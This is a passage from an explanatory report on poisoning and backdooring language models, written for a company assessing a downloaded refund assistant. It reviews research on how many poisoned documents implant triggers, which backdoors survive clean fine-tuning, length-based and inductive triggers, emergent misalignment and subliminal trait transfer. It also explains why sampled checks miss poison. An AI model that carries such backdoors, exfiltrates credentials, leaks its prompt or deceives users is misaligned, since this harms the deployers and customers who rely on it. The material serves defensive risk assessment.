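where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. A simple theory predicts that a is 2. A small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near the best setting of the weights the loss rises with the square of that distance, so doubling the poison would quadruple the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. They attribute this to rare examples that carry much of what a model learns, and show that such data can produce fractional exponents in a simplified model.

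Graf and colleagues planted comments in training data that favoured one entity, such as a product, over a rival. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of tokens raised the preference for the favoured entity by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points respectively, so a hundredfold increase in poison had about six times the effect.

In both experiments, a higher percentage also meant more poisoned text, so neither shows whether the percentage or the amount matters. Still, because propaganda competes with clean text, there is good reason to expect the percentage to matter more here than it does with a backdoor. 250 documents may therefore not be enough to change a model's answers about a well-covered subject.

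### Are larger models easier to poison?

Early evidence on how model size affects poisoning was mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported that 100 poisoned examples made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify text more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. In the study's second attack, however, the largest model was the least affected.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison of 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, including 25 to 100 poisoned ones (0.5 to 2 per cent). One of the three datasets taught models to answer harmful requests, another taught a political bias, and the third planted a backdoor that made models write code with security flaws when the prompt mentioned a particular year.

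Larger models learned significantly more of the bad behaviour from the first two datasets. The backdoor dataset, whose attack is most like the ones Souly and colleagues studied, showed the same trend, but it could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). One model family, Gemma-2, showed the reverse trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest version may be unusually vulnerable, rather than its larger ones unusually robust. Without Gemma-2, the backdoor trend was also significant.

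This suggests another explanation for the near-constant number of documents. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned document while their larger corpora dilute it, and the two effects may happen to cancel. The runs with half and twice the usual amount of clean text are evidence against this, because they changed the size of the corpus without changing the model and showed little dilution. But they covered only a fourfold range of clean text and only the two smallest models.

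In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) had considerable success with only ten poisoned examples, which they mixed with 1,000 clean ones to fine-tune 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The attack makes a model include a chosen word, such as a year or a country, in its answers on one kind of task, such as writing poems, and it uses no trigger phrase. Averaged over 16 versions of the attack, the chosen word appeared in 38.8 per cent of the poems. With the most effective version for each model, the rate exceeded 70 per cent in 11 of the 12 models. The word appeared in only about 0.5 per cent of answers to other tasks.

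Ten poisoned examples were enough for Sun and colleagues' models, while GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90. One reason is that their models trained on each example six times, for 60 exposures to poison in total, while GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on each example once. Their clean data also contained no examples of the targeted task to counteract the poison. An attacker who wanted the refund assistant to overpay on ordinary complaints about duplicate charges would probably need more examples or a trigger, because the poison would compete with all the tickets in which staff handled such complaints correctly.

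Mentioning a fixed word five times in each poisoned example, instead of once, raised the average success rate from 26.0 to 57.7 per cent. Longer answers were harder to poison, and the rate fell from 33.7 per cent for 100-word answers to 11.4 per cent for 1,000-word ones.

The training method made an even bigger difference. The average was 43.1 per cent with LoRA, which trains a small adapter, and 4.7 per cent when the researchers trained all the weights. They attribute the gap to full training spreading the poison's signal over many more weights. But their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, and Souly and colleagues found that a higher learning rate by itself reduces the number of poisoned examples needed. A company shouldn't treat training all the weights as a defence until someone has compared the two methods at the same learning rate.

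Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship between model size and attack success, which seems to contradict Bowen and colleagues. But differences between model families can hide a trend within each one. On the poem task, the success rate for the Qwen-2 family rises from 30.1 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 52.2 per cent at 14 billion, then falls to 47.6 per cent at 32 billion. For Gemma-2, it falls from 38.4 per cent at 2 billion to 35.8 per cent at 9 billion. This resembles the pattern that Bowen and colleagues found, with Gemma-2 as the exception, although a handful of models on one task is weak evidence. Neither study gives deployers reason to think that a larger model will be harder to poison.

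### Limits of the 250 figure

The 250 documents planted a harmless payload that is among the easiest to teach. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run an attacker's command. They found that 250 documents had no effect after post-training at any model size they tested. In their 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

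Souly and colleagues didn't post-train their 72 models, and in separate tests a simplified form of post-training removed most of the language-switching backdoor. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. None of the 72 was trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter, and developers often train small models on much more text than that. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger models or with more harmful behaviour.

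Staying below this figure doesn't guarantee safety either. Sun and colleagues' attack worked with ten examples. Souly and colleagues used simple poison and did not try to find the smallest amount that would work, so a skilled attacker might succeed with less.

### Using the figure in an assessment

The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes that poisoning could be more feasible than people believed. That is a fair reading, because an attacker can easily write 250 documents but not 155,000. But Anthropic points out that getting any documents into a training set was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number needed. It adds that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. An assessor should therefore consider how much text an outsider could get into the training set, as well as how many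 documents.

Suppose the accounting company has 100,000 tickets in its fine-tuning set. A hundred poisoned tickets would be only 0.1 per cent of the total, but similar numbers have been enough to plant backdoors in experiments. Adding another year of clean tickets would probably do little to weaken their effect. For each source of data, the company should estimate how many complete poisoned examples one person could add before the next round of training. A member of the contractor's staff could add far more than a customer could.

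Percentages remain useful for working out whether anyone would find the poison. A corpus of 260 billion tokens holds about 155 million documents of 1,680 tokens. If 0.1 per cent of them were poison, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. If only 250 were, the chance that the sample contained even one would be

1 − (1 − 250/155,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 per cent.

The company should assume that a determined stranger could have placed a few hundred documents in the web text used to train its downloaded model. That possibility doesn't show that the model has a backdoor, but the company shouldn't count a developer's assurance that the corpus was too big to poison as evidence against one.

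## Checking whether a planted behaviour survives later training

The accounting company can't inspect the web text its downloaded model was pretrained on. But the original developer later post-trained the model, and the company then fine-tuned it on support tickets. If the data used in those later stages was clean, training on it might have removed whatever an attacker planted earlier. Whether a deployer can count on this depends on what the attacker planted, how firmly the model learned it and what the later data contained.

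### Early evidence

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by writing code with security flaws. The backdoors survived standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), even adversarial training aimed at the unsafe behaviour didn't reliably remove it. In some cases this training taught models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

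Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, with large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. They instead poisoned 0.1 per cent of a pretraining corpus, then fine-tuned and preference-trained the models on clean conversations. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. One trigger produced gibberish in up to 100 per cent of answers, another made models repeat their prompts, and an attack with no trigger made them favour one product over another or state a false fact.

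The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive. This is only weak evidence that safety training removes such backdoors, because the trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text. The researchers suggest that the models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer even before the safety training.

### A command planted in pretraining

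Hu and colleagues tried a more dangerous payload, which makes an agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. They then trained the models in three clean stages: fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

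They compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some demonstrated the behaviour in an invented conversation, where a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated the behaviour as a rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines.

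Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success if any of the 32 contained the command. The table gives the results for rule-stating documents after all three clean stages, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
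| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

On prompts without a trigger, the post-trained models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of answers. They also did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary command-line tasks, so a deployer's acceptance tests would have shown nothing wrong.

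Fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor more effective. In the largest model, the file-path trigger had a success rate of 30.2 per cent before post-training, with individual runs ranging from 1.3 to 85.0 per cent. The rate rose to 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning and stayed near that level through the other two stages. The researchers explain that the base model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Once fine-tuning taught it that format, it could act on what it had learned from the poisoned data. Finding no backdoor in a base model is therefore poor evidence that an assistant built from it has none.

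### Why stating a rule worked better

Documents that demonstrated the behaviour were far less effective. In the largest model they reached 3.2 per cent with the file-path trigger and 0.0 per cent with the rare string, even with 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding in conversation, which clean conversations can then overwrite. A stated rule is more like a fact about the world. Clean fine-tuning teaches the agent to use its tools but does not contradict the false claim, so the agent can still act on it. Højmark and colleagues' invented documents about graders likewise changed a model's behaviour without containing any demonstrations.

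The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The rule-stating documents came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, so greater variety may account for some of the difference. The demonstrations also used other models' conversation formats, because an attacker wouldn't know which format the developer would choose. Whatever the reason, a filter that looks for fake conversations would miss the rule-stating documents, which were the more effective poison.

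The file-path trigger worked about equally well on paths that appeared in the poison and on new ones (92.2 and 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning), so the model had learned a class of paths rather than memorising a list. This doesn't explain why the file-path trigger worked so much more often than the rare string (92.7 against 10.5 per cent). The two tests also used different kinds of request. The file paths appeared in requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. The rare string appeared in text attached to unrelated chores, and the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything.

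Some of the gap probably comes from how well the payload suited the request. Models trained without poison never produced the command in either test, so setup requests alone don't cause it. But Hu and colleagues don't report how often the poisoned models ran it on setup requests that mentioned some other path. The refund assistant would be exposed in the same way, because an oversized refund is a natural response to a customer asking for a refund.

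### Smaller amounts of poison

With less poison, the backdoor was much weaker but didn't always disappear. Hu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model once at each of three doses, using rule-stating documents and the rare string. After all the clean training, and again allowing 32 attempts, the trigger worked on 20.0 per cent of prompts with the full dose, 0.8 per cent with 50,000 documents and 1.4 per cent with 2,500. The researchers attribute the smallest dose's higher rate than the middle dose's to noise.

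Results vary too much between runs for any threshold to be reliable. Across three runs at the full dose that differed only in their random seed, the rare string's success rate in the largest model ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent. In one other run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8 per cent with 50,000 documents. This was far higher than the 4-billion-parameter model's rate with the same number of documents, and higher than the 4.0 per cent average for 1.7-billion-parameter models with 500,000.

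The more important gap is in the tests of the file-path trigger. In the largest model, Hu and colleagues tried this trigger only with 250 documents, which had no effect, and with about 500,000, so nobody knows how many documents the most effective version of the attack needs.

### One attempt or thirty-two

A success rate of 92.7 per cent over 32 attempts can describe very different backdoors. If each attempt at prompt i succeeds independently with probability pᵢ, the reported figure is the average over all prompts of

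1 − (1 − pᵢ)³².

If every prompt had the same 8 per cent chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be 1 − 0.92³², or about 93 per cent. Eight per cent is the lowest single-attempt rate that could produce the 32-attempt figure. The actual rate was 50.9 per cent, so this backdoor is much more reliable than that figure alone would guarantee.

For the rare string, the single-attempt success rate of 1.8 per cent would give a 44 per cent chance of at least one success in 32 attempts if all prompts were equally vulnerable. The measured figure was only 10.5 per cent, because the successes were concentrated on a few prompts. On prompts where at least one attempt worked, about 17 per cent of attempts did. An attacker therefore gains very little by repeating a resistant prompt, but may find a vulnerable one by varying the request and can then reuse it. A deployer with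 a fixed number of test attempts should spread them over many different prompts.

The more relevant figure depends on the payload. An attacker who wants to run a program on someone's computer needs only one success, so the 32-attempt figure is appropriate if the agent will encounter the trigger many times. For the refund assistant, each success costs the company one refund, so the expected loss depends on the single-attempt rate. At 50.9 per cent, 100 triggered requests would produce about 51 improper refunds.

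### The deployer's own fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues examined the original developer's training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone in the accounting company's position downloads a model that already has a backdoor and trains it further, in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Their models were coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor made the agent send a file of login credentials to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code.

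The simulated deployer fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of successful work and then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The researchers tested each model once in each of 100 triggered situations.

| Model size (parameters) | As downloaded | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
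| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. This is probably because the trigger never appeared in the reinforcement learning tasks, so no reward depended on how the agent responded to it. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible, the 30-billion-parameter model's backdoor rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning, though with 100 situations the increase could be chance. Boisvert and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved agents' performance without removing a backdoor.

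More fine-tuning lowered the rate substantially only when the data was new. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 20 to 17 per cent. Starting from that 17 per cent, 3,100 updates on unused records lowered it to 2 per cent, while a shorter run on the old records left it at 16. But the new records were of failed attempts, which may also have contributed to the drop. The accounting company fine-tunes on recent tickets every three months, which may gradually weaken a backdoor in the downloaded model. Each round also gives attackers another chance to add poisoned data.

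To explain why some backdoors last longer, Zhan and colleagues approximate the effect of one clean update. Let L_b be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload. G_b and G_c are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the clean training loss, and η is the learning rate. Then

L_b after the update ≈ L_b before it − η G_b · G_c.

Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. Survival should therefore depend on how strong the backdoor is at the start and how compatible it is with the clean data. The researchers tested this by varying one factor while holding the other roughly constant. The backdoors that started weakest worked 23 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, and those that started strongest worked up to 95 per cent of the time. Greater compatibility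 generally improved survival too. The formula covers only one small update, so it can't predict the result of thousands.

An attacker can use the same two factors. Zhan and colleagues adjusted the 7-billion-parameter model before release to improve both, without access to the deployer's data. Its backdoor then worked 74 per cent of the time after clean fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with 20 per cent without the adjustment. A deployer that measures how quickly an ordinary backdoor fades will therefore underestimate how long a backdoor survives when an attacker has prepared it to last.

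Planting the backdoor left a visible sign in one case, where the 30-billion-parameter model's success rate on a standard coding benchmark fell from 33.7 to 6.7 per cent. A deployer that compared its copy's score with the original developer's published scores would notice a drop that large, but a more careful attacker might avoid causing one.

The customer-service backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' study still worked more than 90 per cent of the time after clean fine-tuning, compared with 7 to 20 per cent for the unadjusted models in Zhan and colleagues' study. The two studies used different tasks, models and training data, and nobody has shown which difference matters, so a deployer can't safely assume that either figure applies to its own model.

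In 115 experiments reported in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent that already had one backdoor so as to add a second. The original backdoor disappeared about 56 per cent of the time. In other cases it survived in full or in part, or its trigger started to set off the second backdoor's payload. A tester who looked only for the original payload would wrongly count that last outcome as a removal. Because the later data was also poisoned, the 56 per cent figure does not estimate how often clean fine-tuning would remove a backdoor.

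### Planted preferences that faded

Graf and colleagues' training experiments suggest the opposite of Hu and colleagues' results. Graf's team planted a preference for one brand over a rival, with no trigger, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safety examples. They measured the preference by checking which of two answers the model gave a higher probability, where the answers were identical except that the brand names were swapped. The table shows how the preference differed from an unpoisoned model's when 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens were poison.

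| Model size (parameters) | Shift before fine-tuning (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) | Share remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All the models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it during fine-tuning. The shift that remained in the two largest may be mostly noise. In the 709-million-parameter model, a hundredth of the poison left a bigger shift (1.5 points) than the full amount did. Poison written as plain text, without question and answer labels, had no positive effect on the largest model after fine-tuning.

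In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger models kept more of the planted behaviour. The number of training stages can't explain the difference. Graf and colleagues used only fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor was already at 92.0 per cent in the largest model after that same stage. Model size alone can't explain it either, because the two studies' size ranges overlap. The success of Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger quadrupled between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, while Graf and colleagues' models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept almost none of their preference. Graf and colleagues' larger models also received more poisoned text than their smaller ones, because they trained on more text with the same percentage poisoned.

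The payload is a better candidate. Clean conversations include comparisons and recommendations that compete with a planted preference, but they don't affect a backdoor in the same way because they never contain its trigger. A preference that shifts answers by 19 points is also weak compared with a backdoor that works on half of all attempts. In Zhan and colleagues' terms, the preference starts out weaker and is probably less compatible with the clean data. If larger models also form stronger links between a trigger and its payload, both trends with size could be real. But nobody has measured strength or compatibility in either set of models.

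The payload can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences, including for the same three pairs of brands. Their models had up to 7 billion parameters and still favoured the planted answers after clean fine-tuning and preference training. Model size had no clear effect on these preferences. Their clean data was different, so the later training recipe probably matters as well. The most direct test would be to plant a preference and a triggered command in the same models and give them identical clean training.

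For now, a deployer has more reason to worry that a triggered action will survive later training than that a mild bias will. A bias is also easier to find, since testers can ask about competing brands without knowing any trigger.

### A trigger that ordinary use sets off

Triggers usually survive later training because clean data doesn't contain them, but *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses input length as the trigger, which clean data does contain. A language model has to track the position of each token to know the order of the words, so it always has information about length. The researchers trained models to misbehave when the input reached a certain number of tokens. The text can be ordinary, and in their tests a backdoor scanner failed to flag the models.

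Researchers trained a model to reveal its system prompt when the input reached 64 tokens. It did so 75 per cent of the time at 65 tokens and every time at 67, even when it had never seen the prompt before. They then retrained the model on news classification, an unrelated task. It still revealed its prompt about 40 per cent of the time, while its accuracy on the new task was almost the same as a clean model's (91.55 against 91.68 per cent). In a separate news-classification experiment, 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91 per cent, but the 40 per cent figure doesn't show how much of that backdoor would survive retraining.

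The retraining data probably included some inputs long enough to meet the trigger condition, paired with harmless answers, which may partly explain the drop. In another test, the researchers mixed clean examples that met the condition into the original training data. Increasing the number of these examples from 20 to 100 lowered the success rate of a trigger set to one exact length from 97 to 78 per cent. For a trigger that covered every length above a threshold, the rate fell only from 98 to 95 per cent.

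A length trigger can also activate without an attacker present. Wen and colleagues trained a model to email a conversation to an outside address once it became long enough. The model produced the correct email request in 1 per cent of trials below 500 tokens and 75 per cent of those with at least 700, although only 32 trials were that long. If the refund assistant had such a backdoor, tests with short conversations would miss it, and a customer with a complicated complaint could set it off. The company should therefore test long conversations too and compare the results by length.

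### Measuring what fine-tuning removes

A deployer can't test directly for a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know, but it can measure what its own training does to a known one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers include harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs and check how much of each remains at the end. The accounting company could do this on a smaller scale. It could train a harmless backdoor into a spare copy of its downloaded model, such as giving a fixed greeting whenever a made-up word appears, then fine-tune the copy on the usual tickets and count how often the word still triggers the greeting. The copy should never serve customers or become the starting point for another model.

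If the greeting appears in all 100 triggered tests before fine-tuning and in 20 afterwards, the company knows that its training weakens a simple backdoor but doesn't remove it. Even if the greeting never appeared again, a real backdoor could survive, because an attacker might have planted a stronger one or chosen a payload closer to the assistant's normal work. The company should repeat the test with a harmless payload that uses a tool, such as looking up a particular help article, since a greeting may fade at a different rate from an action. Even then, the results apply only to the backdoors it planted. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, because nobody can guarantee that the training data is clean.

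## Fine-tuning data that changes more than it appears to teach

Fine-tuning on clean tickets may weaken a backdoor in the accounting company's downloaded model, but it can also change behaviour that the tickets never mention. Training adjusts weights that the model uses for every task, so fine-tuning on one task can change how the model behaves on others in ways that a reviewer would not see in the training examples.

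### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which users asked for ordinary programming help and the assistant gave them insecure code without a warning. The model then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash or advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026.

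The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study found a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment with six sets of tests, and misalignment rose on all six, most on deception (by 23.1 percentage points).

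Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned to answer the same requests with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The researchers suggested that insecure code implies bad intentions only when nobody has asked for it. A reviewer can't judge such data from the assistant's answers alone, because the same answers had different effects depending on the request.

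Later work found that this control can also produce misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and put the test questions in a classroom setting like the one in the data. The model gave misaligned answers to 7.1 per cent of these questions and almost none of the plain ones. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3 per cent.

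### Which models it affects

Insecure code has a weaker effect on most open models. The original study found the strongest results in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Across all the models tested, the effect grew with model size.

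Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size when they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, including bad financial advice and false statements. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of each dataset, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

(r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before),

where r is the rate of the misbehaviour. A rise in deception from 60 to 77 per cent, for example, gives 0.425.

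| Model | Average shift, all eight behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in capability (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because none of these models comes near 200 billion parameters and insecure code was one of the weaker datasets here too. Other bad data did affect small models, so a deployer can't assume that a small model is immune. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since a less capable model also gives more wrong answers. Qwen3.8-27B may have been unaffected because the adapter used for fine-tuning was applied to only some of its components. Each result comes from a single training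 run, so the exact ranking may not hold.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during pretraining, and training it to sabotage users' code may strengthen its imitation of malicious speakers in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern pushed the original model towards misalignment more effectively than strengthening any other pattern examined. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening single patterns made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting such patterns returned misaligned models almost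 to normal.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They recorded the model's internal activity for each test prompt before fine-tuning and measured how far it lay from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, and the rank correlation with distance averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Writing the same training content as code instead of advice lowered the rate of misalignment by about half on average. When the researchers prompted a model to play an evil character instead of fine-tuning it, they found no such relationship between distance and harmful answers.

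These results are evidence against a complete switch to an evil character. They don't rule out a character that appears mainly in contexts resembling the training data, which is close to how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their findings. The distance measure is also more useful to a deployer, who can use it before fine-tuning to help choose which prompts to test.

The length of training also affects misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning and found that most learned the task before they became misaligned. In one DeepSeek run, alignment held until step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93 per cent of the task. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various training schedules and found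 none that improved broad alignment while fitting the training data equally well. Both results could hold if learning the last few per cent of the task causes most of the misalignment. A company that stops early still has to test for misalignment to know when to stop.

Apparent fixes for misalignment also need to be checked. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length explained most of the improvement when a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately.

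### Triggers that nobody wrote down

Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing bad data with plenty of good data can hide emergent misalignment rather than prevent it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent helpful conversations. The model passed the ordinary tests, but gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time when instructed in a system prompt to lay out its answers like the programming examples. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. No training example mentioned fishing trips, so the model had generalised the trigger as well as the behaviour.

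*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) uses such inferences to attack models. In an inductive backdoor, the model infers the trigger and the behaviour, so neither has to appear in the data. Suppose that in some of the accounting company's tickets, customers who complain in the month of their subscription anniversary get a full refund, and that these examples run from January to October. A model that infers the rule would also overpay in November, but a search of the tickets for November refunds would find nothing wrong.

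One of the paper's datasets contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. All 90 questions requested the same unusual answer format. When prompted to use that format, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on this dataset answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned, but it otherwise behaved normally. The data here included the trigger but no examples of the harmful behaviour, and a reviewer could have approved each answer individually.

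The same paper fine-tuned models to name birds using 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book. GPT-4.1 then behaved like someone from the nineteenth century on other subjects, but the effect was much weaker in open models. The attack therefore depends on the model generalizing as the attacker expects.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model by training on data the teacher generated, even though the data's content is unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists then prefers owls, although the lists contain no apparent reference to them.

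A likely reason is that the trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. If the student started as the same model, the weight changes that best reproduce those choices also give it the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the trait as a single direction in the model's internal activity, which training copies into the student. In the original experiments, the preference did not pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to Qwen.

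Researchers have since transferred more worrying traits. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and none with male names. Numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess raised a student's rate of attempted cheating from 10.9 to 58.3 per cent. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens. These probabilities carry more information than the finished text, and someone who only buys text from a supplier doesn't receive them.

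The fragility of the effect depends on how the teacher got its trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher its preference through a prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of an adapter, and it usually faded when the system prompt differed between training and testing. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training but only 12.9 per cent with none, close to the 8.9 per cent before training. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) put the preference directly into the teacher's internal activity. The preference then transferred even when they trained all the student's weights, and it also reached Llama and Phi models that the prompt method had failed to affect. Accidental transfer may therefore be unreliable, but an attacker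 who controls the teacher can make transfer much stronger.

Rewording the data is a poor defence. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. The accounting company would face this risk if it filled gaps in its tickets with conversations written by another version of the model it had downloaded. It would need to test that version as well as read the conversations.

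### Clean data that creates a backdoor

Earlier experiments showed that adding clean data often fails to weaken a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can even create one. A teacher model that always answered in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A Qwen3-8B student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, the student answered in German on 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

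The student used no German after training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as on the full mixture, so longer training doesn't explain the result. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean data, it used German at most 4 per cent of the time.

The effect also occurred without a teacher. After training on 600 old-fashioned bird names given to a user called Michael, Qwen3-8B behaved like someone from the nineteenth century in 8.1 per cent of its answers to him. This rose to 71.9 per cent when the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names. In a third experiment, the poisoned examples paired a system prompt asking the model to do whatever passed with answers that gamed their grading criteria. Misaligned answers under that prompt rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent when clean examples made up four-fifths of a training set of the same size.

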